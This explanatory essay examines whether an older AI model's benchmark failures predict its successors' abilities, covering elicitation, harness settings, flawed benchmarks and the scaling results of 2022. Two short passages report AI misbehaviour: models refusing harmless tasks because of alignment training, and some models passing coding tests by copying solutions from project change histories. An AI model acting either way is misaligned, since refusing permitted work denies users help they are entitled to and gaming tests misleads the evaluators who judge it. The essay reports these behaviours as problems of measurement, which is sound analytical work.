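# What an older AI model's failures show about its successors

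## The inference from an old failure to a new model

When an AI model fails a test, people often treat the result as a fact about what AI can do. But developers release new models every few months, so by the time a teacher, a doctor or a regulator hears about the result, a newer model has usually replaced the one that failed. It takes evidence to tell whether the newer model fails too, and the answer varies a good deal from one kind of task to another.

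An ordinary example is *Designing life science assessments in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study of university teaching that came out in the journal PLOS One in April 2026. Kwong, Magnano and colleagues gave ChatGPT doctoral-level questions on experimental design and compared its answers with those of doctoral students. They sorted the questions by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to rank mental work from remembering a fact to creating something new. They concluded that the students "consistently outperform GAI" (generative AI) on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. Most of the gap came from the "apply" level, where a student has to identify and justify experimental controls learned in the course.

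Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes reading that claim in the autumn of 2026 and then checking the methods section. Every AI answer in the study came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, eight months before the paper, and by the time Turner read the paper, other researchers were testing GPT-6.1-Sol.

Turner thinks the study is sound and well written, and notes that its discussion section acknowledges the limitation. The journal received the manuscript in December 2025, so much of the work probably dates from 2024 or 2025. The problem is one innocent substitution, "GAI" for "GPT-4o", which is easy to make and overlook.

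*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, found that the typical tested model was well behind the best one available. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the same substitution with an invented case. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o, with no tools, no web search and no reasoning setting. The abstract reads "LLMs [large language models] fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper turns this into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads both believes it. Each person behaves reasonably, but the test conditions are lost along the way. Gringras and Salahshoor also warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Doctoral students may well outperform GPT-6.1-Sol on experimental controls too, but the study of GPT-4o can't establish whether they do.

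### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the reasoning from an old failure to a present inability runs like this:

1. Model M failed test T.
2. Failing T shows that M lacked capability C.
3. What M lacked, its successor lacks too.
4. M is close enough to today's models for premise 3 to matter.

So today's models lack C.

Any one of the four premises can be false while the other three are true, and the later sections take them in turn. A successor is a later model, from any company, that takes an earlier one's place at the frontier, which is the set of most capable models in existence at a given date. We call the third premise carry-over, and name it because so much depends on it and so few people state it.

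The first premise is usually the safest, since it only reports what happened, but it can still be false. The answer key may contain errors, or the paper may name the product but not the model. "ChatGPT" has run on many models, so a study that names only ChatGPT leaves M unknown. Kwong and colleagues named the model they tested.

Whether a model failed also depends on which scores count as failure, and someone has to decide that for most tests. The same result can be a failure by one standard and a success by another. The PLOS One study used a group of doctoral students as its standard. Other studies may use a pass mark or the score expected from blind guessing.

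The second premise depends on what a capability is. Here it means a task that a model can do reliably under some feasible way of using it, whether or not a given test brings it out. Saying that a model lacked a capability is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that it failed a test. It means that every feasible way of using the model would have failed, when the test covered only one or a few.

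A failure that is likely to persist in the next model may still be weak evidence about a model three changes later. Suppose, for illustration, that an inability has an 80% chance of surviving each change of model, independently of earlier changes. It then has a 64% chance of surviving two changes and about a 51% chance of surviving three.

When a premise fails, the argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A critic who shows that a study is out of date has therefore not shown that the models have improved, and today's models may still lack C.

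### What changes between one model and the next

Judging whether an old model's failure carries over to its successor requires some idea of what the successor is made of. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them.

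Pre-training first gives the model's parameters useful values. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and checks, at each position, the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. The model acquires whatever helps it predict, including skills such as French or long division that nobody programs in, so the developer cannot infer its capabilities from the training plan and has to find them by testing.

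Three quantities give the size of a pre-training run: the number of parameters, the number of training tokens (the amount of text), and the compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations. For the usual designs they stand in a simple relation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

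A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so when given an exam question, it may produce another exam question, since that is what tends to come next in an exam paper. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. They often follow it with a round of training based on people's ratings of the model's answers.

Reasoning models go through an additional kind of training. The developer gives the model problems whose solutions a program can check and rewards it for correct answers, and the model learns to write out its reasoning at length before answering. Many of these models have a setting for how much reasoning they do. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that researchers who tested models in early 2023 had no such setting.

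A test result can also depend on elicitation and the harness. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. Neither is part of the model in the narrow sense, but developers now train models with such tools in mind.

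A successor may differ from its predecessor in size, in the amount and quality of its training text, in its later training, and in the tools it can use. Anyone who infers that the successor will fail where its predecessor did is assuming that none of these changes supplies the missing capability. That assumption seems reasonable when the model lacks a fact that no training text contains, provided it cannot look things up. It seems much weaker for multi-step arithmetic, because reasoning training teaches models to work through problems at greater length.

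### How a benchmark produces a score

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models. One of the best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), students gathered its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, a postgraduate admissions test. The questions cover 57 subjects in the humanities, social sciences, natural sciences and other fields, and 14,079 of them make up the test itself.

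*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), a statistical analysis of MMLU results, uses the common format, in which the model receives a line naming the subject, five example questions with their correct answers, and a new question with four options. A program checks the model's choice against the answer key, and the score is the share of correct answers.

With four options per question, a model that knows none of the answers still scores 25% on average by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing about 20% of the answers. Real models' answers do not divide so neatly into known and guessed, but the formula shows why a score of 40% can overstate how much a model knows.

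Whether M "failed" can also depend on how many questions the tester asked, because chance affects low scores more on shorter tests. On a hundred questions in one subject, a pure guesser's score has a standard deviation of a little over four percentage points, so a score of 30% is no sign of knowledge. Over the whole test, the standard deviation is less than half a point, and 30% would be well above what guessing produces.

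Scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because scoring 60% on a hard test may require more capability than scoring 90% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one attempt at a common scale. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number per model, estimating the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' capability together. This makes it possible to compare two models even if they weren't tested on all the same benchmarks. GPT-5's score is set at 150 by definition. Gringras and Salahshoor give 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference of 7.9 points between two Anthropic models one major version and one size class apart.

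The index is useful for the fourth premise because it measures how far M was from the frontier. It is much less useful for the other premises. Two models with the same ECI can differ widely on a particular task, and an eight-point gap between two models does not show whether they differ in the capability in question.

### Three conclusions that people run together

"AI cannot do X" can mean at least three things: that current models cannot do X, that the next model won't be able to, or that no model of this kind ever could. Writers switch between these meanings within a paragraph, often without noticing, and evidence for one may give little support to the others.

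A study of attention involves all three. In psychology's Stroop test, people see colour words in ink of a different colour, such as RED in blue, and name the colour of the ink. They have to hold back the habit of reading, and they manage it even over long lists. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) reported in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that leading models failed as the lists grew longer. The press release from the journal PNAS Nexus, *AI fails classic attention test*, gives GPT-4o's accuracy as 91% on lists of five words and 15% on lists of forty. The preprint dates from March 2025 and the journal version from mid-2026.

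The claim about current models is the easiest to check, because researchers can run the test again. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, the work that prompted Turner's post, did this for 50 published findings on 20 newer models. Patel and colleagues did it on a small scale in September 2025 with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only "slight" improvement, as TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* (2026) reports. That is decent evidence about the models of September 2025. But the researchers grant that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can write and run code that does the test without error. If a capability is a task that a model can do under some feasible way of using it, GPT-5 can name the colours. The researchers care about whether the model can do so using only its own attention, which is a narrower question.

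No one can test a model that does not exist yet, so the claim about the next model is a forecast. It needs evidence such as how often similar inabilities have survived earlier changes of model and whether scores were already rising. The retest also helps, since a weakness that persists from GPT-4o to GPT-5 has survived one change, but this is limited evidence because it covers only one change and the sample was small.

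Patel and colleagues also make the far stronger claim that no model of this kind could do it. In the published abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reprints, they call transformer attention "fundamentally limited" in resolving such conflicts over long stretches of text. They argue that this is because the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, has no explicit part for the executive control of attention that humans have. The test scores can illustrate this argument about mechanism but can't prove it. The argument also requires that training could not produce the same control inside the parameters without a separate part for it. Transformers have no explicit part for grammar either, yet they learned grammar from text. Executive control may be different, but someone would have to show why, and more failed word lists from GPT-4o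 would not do that.

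## Whether a failed test shows that the capability was missing

The second premise, that a model which failed test T lacked capability C, is hard to establish because it is a claim about every feasible way of using the model. A failure rules out only the method the tester used, and finding another method that worked would show that the model had C.

Social scientists now use language models to classify texts and simulate survey respondents. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tell them that one success is enough to demonstrate a potential capacity, but one failure "is not sufficient to make sweeping claims about lack of capacity".

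Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, made this point in a tweet when GPT-3 was new: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." The tweet is reproduced in a comment of 18 July 2020 in the MetaFilter discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020). Branwen called this a reminder, so he may have said it before. He added that when GPT-3 failed him, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked, and he concluded that "the failure was mine".

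A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each next token. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that GPT-3 could then give the same wrong answer every time, even if other settings would almost always have produced the right one.

Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to a wrong answer and 20% to each of three correct answers that begin with different words. At temperature zero it always gives the wrong answer, so a tester who repeats the question a hundred times sees the same failure a hundred times. With ordinary sampling it is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote over a hundred samples would be right about 97% of the time.

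A passed test can also mislead, because a model can guess the right option or reproduce an answer it saw in training without being able to solve the problem. Branwen's sentence holds for successes that neither luck nor memory explains.

### Four causes of failure and what they mean for a successor

Argyle and colleagues give four reasons why a model may fail at a task and a remedy for each. The remedies are a fair guide to what a successor will do.

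The task may be beyond any language model, in which case the next one will fail too and the researcher needs a different kind of tool. Of the four causes, only this one directly supports the inference that a failure will carry over to later models, and it is the hardest to establish. In April 2025, Argyle and colleagues gave complex reasoning as an example of such a task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) later credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory.

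Argyle and colleagues also give the example of several chatbots that failed to count the letter R in "strawberry". Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters awkward, but a model that can run code can do it with one line. Argyle and colleagues limit their claim to "current" models, and recommend another tool "at least until new AI tools with new potentials are developed". With that limit, the category covers only tasks that no existing model can do, and we can learn little from it about the next model.

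The task may also be beyond the particular model. A model that saw hardly any text in some language will translate it badly, and training on more text in that language could fix this. In such a case the failed test does show that the capability was missing, but the successor may well have it. Argyle and colleagues note that models from one family tend to perform alike, so a developer's next minor version may share the gap. The way to check is to repeat the test on models of other sizes and from other developers. If a rival's model already passes, the gap is not a limit of language models in general.

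Alignment training, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, can also hide a capability. It sometimes makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Several researchers found models failing or refusing a task because the prompt contained a racial stereotype, even when the stereotype had nothing to do with the task. Researchers may get around this with a different prompt or another developer's model. They can also fine-tune the model themselves, though this costs more and sometimes damages its other abilities. In such cases the old model had the capability and the successor probably has it too, but whether a test shows it depends on what the developer has trained the successor to refuse, so a more capable successor could even score lower.

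Finally, the researcher may have prompted the model badly. Small changes in a prompt's wording or order can change the result a good deal, and a trick that works on one model often doesn't help another. The remedy is to work more on the prompt. In this case the old model could already do the task, so its successor very likely can too. The successor may also pass the original test with the same bad prompt, and people will then wrongly conclude that the capability is new.

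It is often unclear which of these causes is at work, and Argyle and colleagues warn against two opposite mistakes. Overinterpretation is taking a low-level failure, such as a poor prompt, for a high-level one, such as a general incapacity of language models. Researchers who claim a general incapacity have to rule out the other explanations convincingly. Underinterpretation is blaming the prompt when the model's training is the real problem. The researcher then keeps rewriting the prompt for an improvement that may never come. This mostly wastes the researcher's own time, whereas overinterpretation misleads readers, who may never see the prompts.

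### When the test is at fault

All four explanations assume that the test was sound, and sometimes it isn't. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports and feature requests in twelve Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and succeeds only if its fix passes automatic checks it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection from an older one, after three experts independently reviewed each problem.

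OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the problem description did not mention, and another 5.1% had other faults.

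One task, from the pylint project, is to make a program read Python type hints. The tests load a function named get_annotation, but the task description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another task, from the mathematics library sympy, has tests for three separate bugs but a description of only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed on the other two.

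The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that o3 struggled with, so it amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. But the best score had already reached 80.9%, which means the best model failed about 95 problems, not many more than the number of faulty ones.

Faults like these matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, 10 of them faulty in a way that makes everyone fail. A model that solves half of the 90 sound problems fails 55 in all, and the faults account for 18% of its failures. A later model that solves 95% of the sound problems fails 14.5 on average, and the faults account for 69%. Every successor also fails the same ten problems, so someone who sees only the scores can't distinguish the faults from a real and lasting limit on what models can do.

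Even in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, a benchmark can contain errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written and checked by experts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch released a new version of the benchmark on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The errors affected 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part.

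A model scores one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, so an error in the answer key turns a correct solution into a failure. A misprint in the problem can do the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem with an error in its statement, which several models had solved correctly as printed. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the June correction while rankings stayed broadly similar. The faulty version therefore ranked the models reasonably well but was a poor guide to what they could not do.

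OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. By then, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%, which is higher than the roughly 70% possible if models failed every broken task.

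Some models must therefore have passed broken tasks. Some checks are so incomplete that a partial fix passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them it recalled release notes that mention the parameter the tests required. OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, but these findings also count against its models' successes. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

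### How far elicitation can move a score

Even when a test is sound, the score can depend heavily on how the tester uses the model. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) wrote that they saw "no single, stable trove of skills" in GPT-3. A reader called janus supported this in a comment with a small experiment on sorting lists of five whole numbers. GPT-3 sorted 28% of the lists correctly when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% when the prompt contained ten solved examples, and 76% when the prompt had no examples but was written in the style of Python documentation.

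Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 ways, so random ordering would succeed less than 1% of the time. Even the 28% result was a sign of some ability, although a tester who stopped there would have reported that GPT-3 fails at sorting. The Python-style prompt added no information about how to sort, so it can't have taught the model to do it. janus didn't give the number of trials, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the differences between them are hard to attribute to chance unless there were very few trials.

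In reply, nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 contained anything like a sorting procedure. The model had probably memorised, in compressed form, many programming tutorials showing short lists before and after sorting, and averaging over these memories usually sorts a short list of small numbers. On this view, the dependence on the prompt is evidence that the ability is shallow. English grammar, which GPT-3 handled reliably almost everywhere, would be an example of a genuine ability.

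The disagreement is about how far the ability extends. If nostalgebraist is right, GPT-3 could often sort five small numbers but would have done much worse on long lists or unfamiliar kinds of items. Even so, the plain-English prompt understated how well it could sort five numbers. Anyone claiming that a model can or cannot "sort" needs to specify the kind of list.

By 2026, testers were measuring similar effects from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it, and in July 2026 OpenAI looked into why.

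The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. The average human tester scored 48%, according to OpenAI, so bad settings explained much of Sol's failure, but not all.

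OpenAI sells the model and the interface with these settings, so an outside measurement was welcome. It came in September 2026, when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the benchmark's semi-private games:

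| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model, Astra, did better in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the Standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,000.

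Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under identical conditions, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should succeed with it too. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Those features contain no solutions to the games, and Astra's users can use them. So 99.9% is the relevant score for judging whether Astra has the capability.

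The harness can also distort a comparison between a model and its successor. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The gain on the same harness was therefore about 55 points, which is still very large, and the other 37 points came from the change of harness.

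### How much effort makes "cannot" credible

The claim that no feasible method will get a model to do a task is testable, because a single working method would refute it. The model's defenders can still blame the prompt, the harness or the answer key, and no number of failed prompts can rule out that another would have worked. This gives some support to the objection that no one could ever show that a model cannot do something, but it is the excuse that can't be tested, not the claim of inability. Someone who keeps blaming the prompt should eventually have to produce one that works.

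Some critics of GPT-3 did try to help it succeed. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, used a prompt that allowed the model to answer "I don't know", added three examples to help it, and reported every question he ran with that prompt. GPT-3 still answered "I don't know" to many quite easy questions. His search was narrow, but those failures are stronger evidence that a capability was missing than a single bad answer from an unknown prompt.

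Argyle and colleagues do not say how many attempts are enough, and a number alone would not mean much. If each new approach has a 30% chance of bringing out a capability that the model has, three approaches will all fail 34% of the time, and ten will all fail about 3% of the time. These figures assume that the approaches are independent, which ten rewordings of one prompt are not. The large gains for GPT-3 came from a different kind of prompt, and those for Sol and Astra came from a different kind of memory.

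How much a failed test shows therefore depends on whether the tester has dealt with the other likely causes of failure. The tester should first confirm that competent people can solve the problems and that the scoring accepts their solutions. Next, the tester can run an easier version of the task in the same harness. If the model fails that too, for no obvious reason, the setup may be at fault. Reading the failed attempts also helps, and is how OpenAI noticed the discarded reasoning. If the attempts contain refusals, the tester has learned little about capability and needs another prompt, another model or some fine-tuning.

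After that, the tester should try several different kinds of prompt, take more than one sample, and use the strongest reasoning setting along with the tools and memory that ordinary users get. The tester can reasonably stop when several quite different changes in a row have had no effect. Argyle and colleagues ask researchers to report the model, the date, how they accessed the model, all the settings and the full prompts, and to put earlier versions of the prompts in an appendix. A sceptical reader can then look for a method that the tester missed.

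How long to keep looking for a capability depends on what the result is for. A teacher who wants to know whether a chatbot can do an assignment for students can probably stop after trying a few kinds of prompt on the best version students can use. Testing the claim that a model cannot help someone break into a computer network takes a much longer search, including fine-tuning if attackers could fine-tune the model, because attackers will keep trying after the tester stops.

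## From GPT-3 to Chinchilla and PaLM: what the gains of 2022 showed

Carry-over, the assumption that a successor lacks whatever its predecessor lacked, had a good test in 2022. People had argued about GPT-3 and collected its failures for two years when, that spring, DeepMind presented Chinchilla and Google presented PaLM. PaLM was mostly a much bigger model of the same kind, while Chinchilla was smaller than GPT-3 but trained on nearly five times as much text. All three models are long obsolete, but the published scores are detailed enough to check which of GPT-3's weaknesses the newer two shared.

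### Why a smaller model did better

After GPT-3, developers mainly made their models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing had 530 billion. The amount of training text stayed near 300 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had recommended something like this, advising developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

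Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. In one experiment they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute levels, so the larger models at each level were trained on less text. At every level, the loss (the average penalty per token) first fell as the models got bigger and then rose again, because the small models had too few parameters and the big ones were trained on too little text. The best model sizes across the levels implied that parameters and text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

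The earlier advice went wrong partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues measured short training runs. During training, the size of each adjustment to the parameters shrinks on a schedule that should match the length of the run. They used one schedule for all their models and took the results for shorter runs from partway through longer ones, when the adjustments were still large. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Many of their models were also very small.

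Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the final losses, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable text is in itself, which no model can improve on. The second term is the cost of having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the cost of having seen a limited amount of text. Putting in the published sizes of three models gives these values:

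| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The GPT-3 row is only a rough guide, because DeepMind fitted the formula using its own text and its own way of splitting text into tokens. Still, the formula implies that GPT-3's limited training text added about four times as much to its prediction error as its limited size did. Under the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only roughly match Chinchilla.

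DeepMind tested the analysis at full scale by training Chinchilla. For the compute that Gopher had used, the analysis recommended a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters, so DeepMind gave Chinchilla 70 billion and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every test. By the same analysis, a model of GPT-3's size needed around 4 trillion tokens, at least twelve times what GPT-3 got. Chinchilla was still a transformer that learned by predicting the next token, so some of GPT-3's failures came from too little training text and not from a limit of the method.

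Besides more training text, Chinchilla had a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) than Gopher, a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. On a model with 680 million parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimiser and the added precision helped on their own. They had only two comparable runs at full scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, so they couldn't separate the effects of the changes at that scale.

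### What Chinchilla gained

On MMLU, with the usual five examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, Gopher 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6% (the Chinchilla paper's abstract has 67.5%). Ordinary human raters averaged 34.5%, and the estimate for experts was 89.8%.

Extra text cannot explain most of the 23.7-point gain, because 16.1 of those points came between GPT-3 and Gopher, which trained on the same number of tokens. Gopher was 1.6 times the size of GPT-3, but the formula predicts almost no benefit from that. Better-chosen training text is a plausible explanation, but nobody can confirm it from these scores, because two companies built the two models from different collections of text. Part of the gap between the scores may not reflect a difference in capability, because GPT-3 reached 53.9% on MMLU with fine-tuning.

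Gopher and Chinchilla are easier to compare. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models, Gopher averaged 54.4% and Chinchilla 65.1%. Chinchilla more than doubled Gopher's score on picking the odd one out (32.5% to 70.9%), and on reading comprehension questions from the GRE it raised the score from 27.3%, not far from guessing, to 53.1%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the score without solved examples rose from 29.5% to 43.6%. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this contrasts starkly with the original TruthfulQA paper's findings. The gain suggests that better pre-training alone can improve truthfulness.

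Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, tied on two (machine learning and medical genetics) and did worse on four:

| Subject | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 37.0% | 32.0% |
| Econometrics | 43.0% | 38.6% |
| Moral scenarios | 40.2% | 36.5% |
| Formal logic | 35.7% | 33.3% |

On a subject with a hundred questions, a five-point difference between two models at this level could easily be luck, so these scores are weak evidence that Chinchilla had got worse and better evidence that it had not improved much. Allowing for lucky guesses, a score of 32% corresponds to knowing about 9% of the answers. Chinchilla also scored only 31.0% on abstract algebra and 31.9% on high-school mathematics, compared with 92.0% on US foreign policy and 91.0% on sociology. A reader in March 2022 could reasonably have concluded from these results that more text teaches a model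 facts but not mathematics.

DeepMind never released Chinchilla to the public, so GPT-3 and similar models were still the best available to anyone outside the company. Even a careful tester could easily have mistaken their limits for those of the best models in existence.

### PaLM and the curves drawn for it

Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about eight times GPT-3's compute. Its ratio of about 1.4 tokens per parameter was close to GPT-3's 1.7 and far below Chinchilla's 20. PaLM's results therefore give a fair idea of what the older ratio could achieve with more compute.

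Lukas Finnveden had already predicted how such a model would perform. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) uses the scores OpenAI published for GPT-3 and its smaller versions. Finnveden rescaled each score so that zero meant random guessing and one meant the best score that seemed achievable, plotted the scores against loss, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each group of tests. An S-curve climbs slowly, steepens, then flattens as it nears the maximum. Finnveden thought the curves gave a sensible middle guess but were more likely to be too low than too high, because the scores so far seemed to follow straight lines and might continue to do so until about 80 or 90%.

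Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* explains that scaling does not directly predict benchmark scores. A model's size and the amount of text it was trained on predict its loss, and a second curve is then needed to predict the score from the loss. The second step is much less certain than the first.

When PaLM's results came out, Finnveden added them to the graph without refitting the curves. Google had not reported a comparable loss, so Finnveden estimated one from PaLM's size and training text. On average, PaLM was almost exactly on trend. It scored above the curve on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and roughly on it for common-sense reasoning and reading. It scored below the curve on completing passages, answering factual questions and Winograd problems, which involve working out what a pronoun refers to.

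Finnveden put little weight on the average because it arbitrarily counted every group of tests equally. The estimate of PaLM's loss also used the scaling rules that Hoffmann and colleagues had just corrected. Two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above a curve based on GPT-3, so if it was only "on trend", it may have done slightly worse than expected.

Repeating the comparison with GPT-4 in 2023 gave similar results, though OpenAI had published only four of the relevant scores. GPT-4 did better than the curve predicted on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. It did worse than predicted on WinoGrande, which tests understanding of pronouns, and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. It did about as well as expected on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The average was again on trend, so a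 simple curve had twice roughly predicted the average gain, but not which tests would lag behind.

### How forecasters did

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest in 2021 on the platform Hypermind. The participants, who competed for prize money, predicted the best score that any model would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first results came in a year later:

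| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Chinchilla achieved the MMLU result, which also passed the June 2023 forecast of 63.4% about fifteen months early. The results on both language benchmarks were outside the range to which the forecasters had given 90% probability. Progress on the altered images, however, was slower than predicted.

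MATH was the bigger surprise. When Steinhardt's group released it in 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems, and at least one person told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far too hard for models. The blog Planned Obsolescence quotes the benchmark's creators, who had found accuracy rising "very slowly with model size" and expected that size alone would not be enough if the trend continued, though they did not say that models would stay bad at mathematics. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on roughly 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, scored 50.3%, writing out its working and taking a majority vote over many attempts. The creators may well have been right that size alone would not be enough, but people who expected slow progress were wrong.

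Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been too optimistic. The miss on MATH is therefore weaker evidence about forecasters than it looks, because so much depended on one release date. The rise in the best score from 7% to 50% in a single step is still striking evidence about how far an older model's failures carry over to its successors.

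The contest was flawed in that its prizes came to only about $80 per participant for each benchmark, and its website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score on a site without that limit. The group gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score in 2026 would still be below what Minerva reached in 2022. Steinhardt, too, had expected slower progress than the contest's forecasters did.

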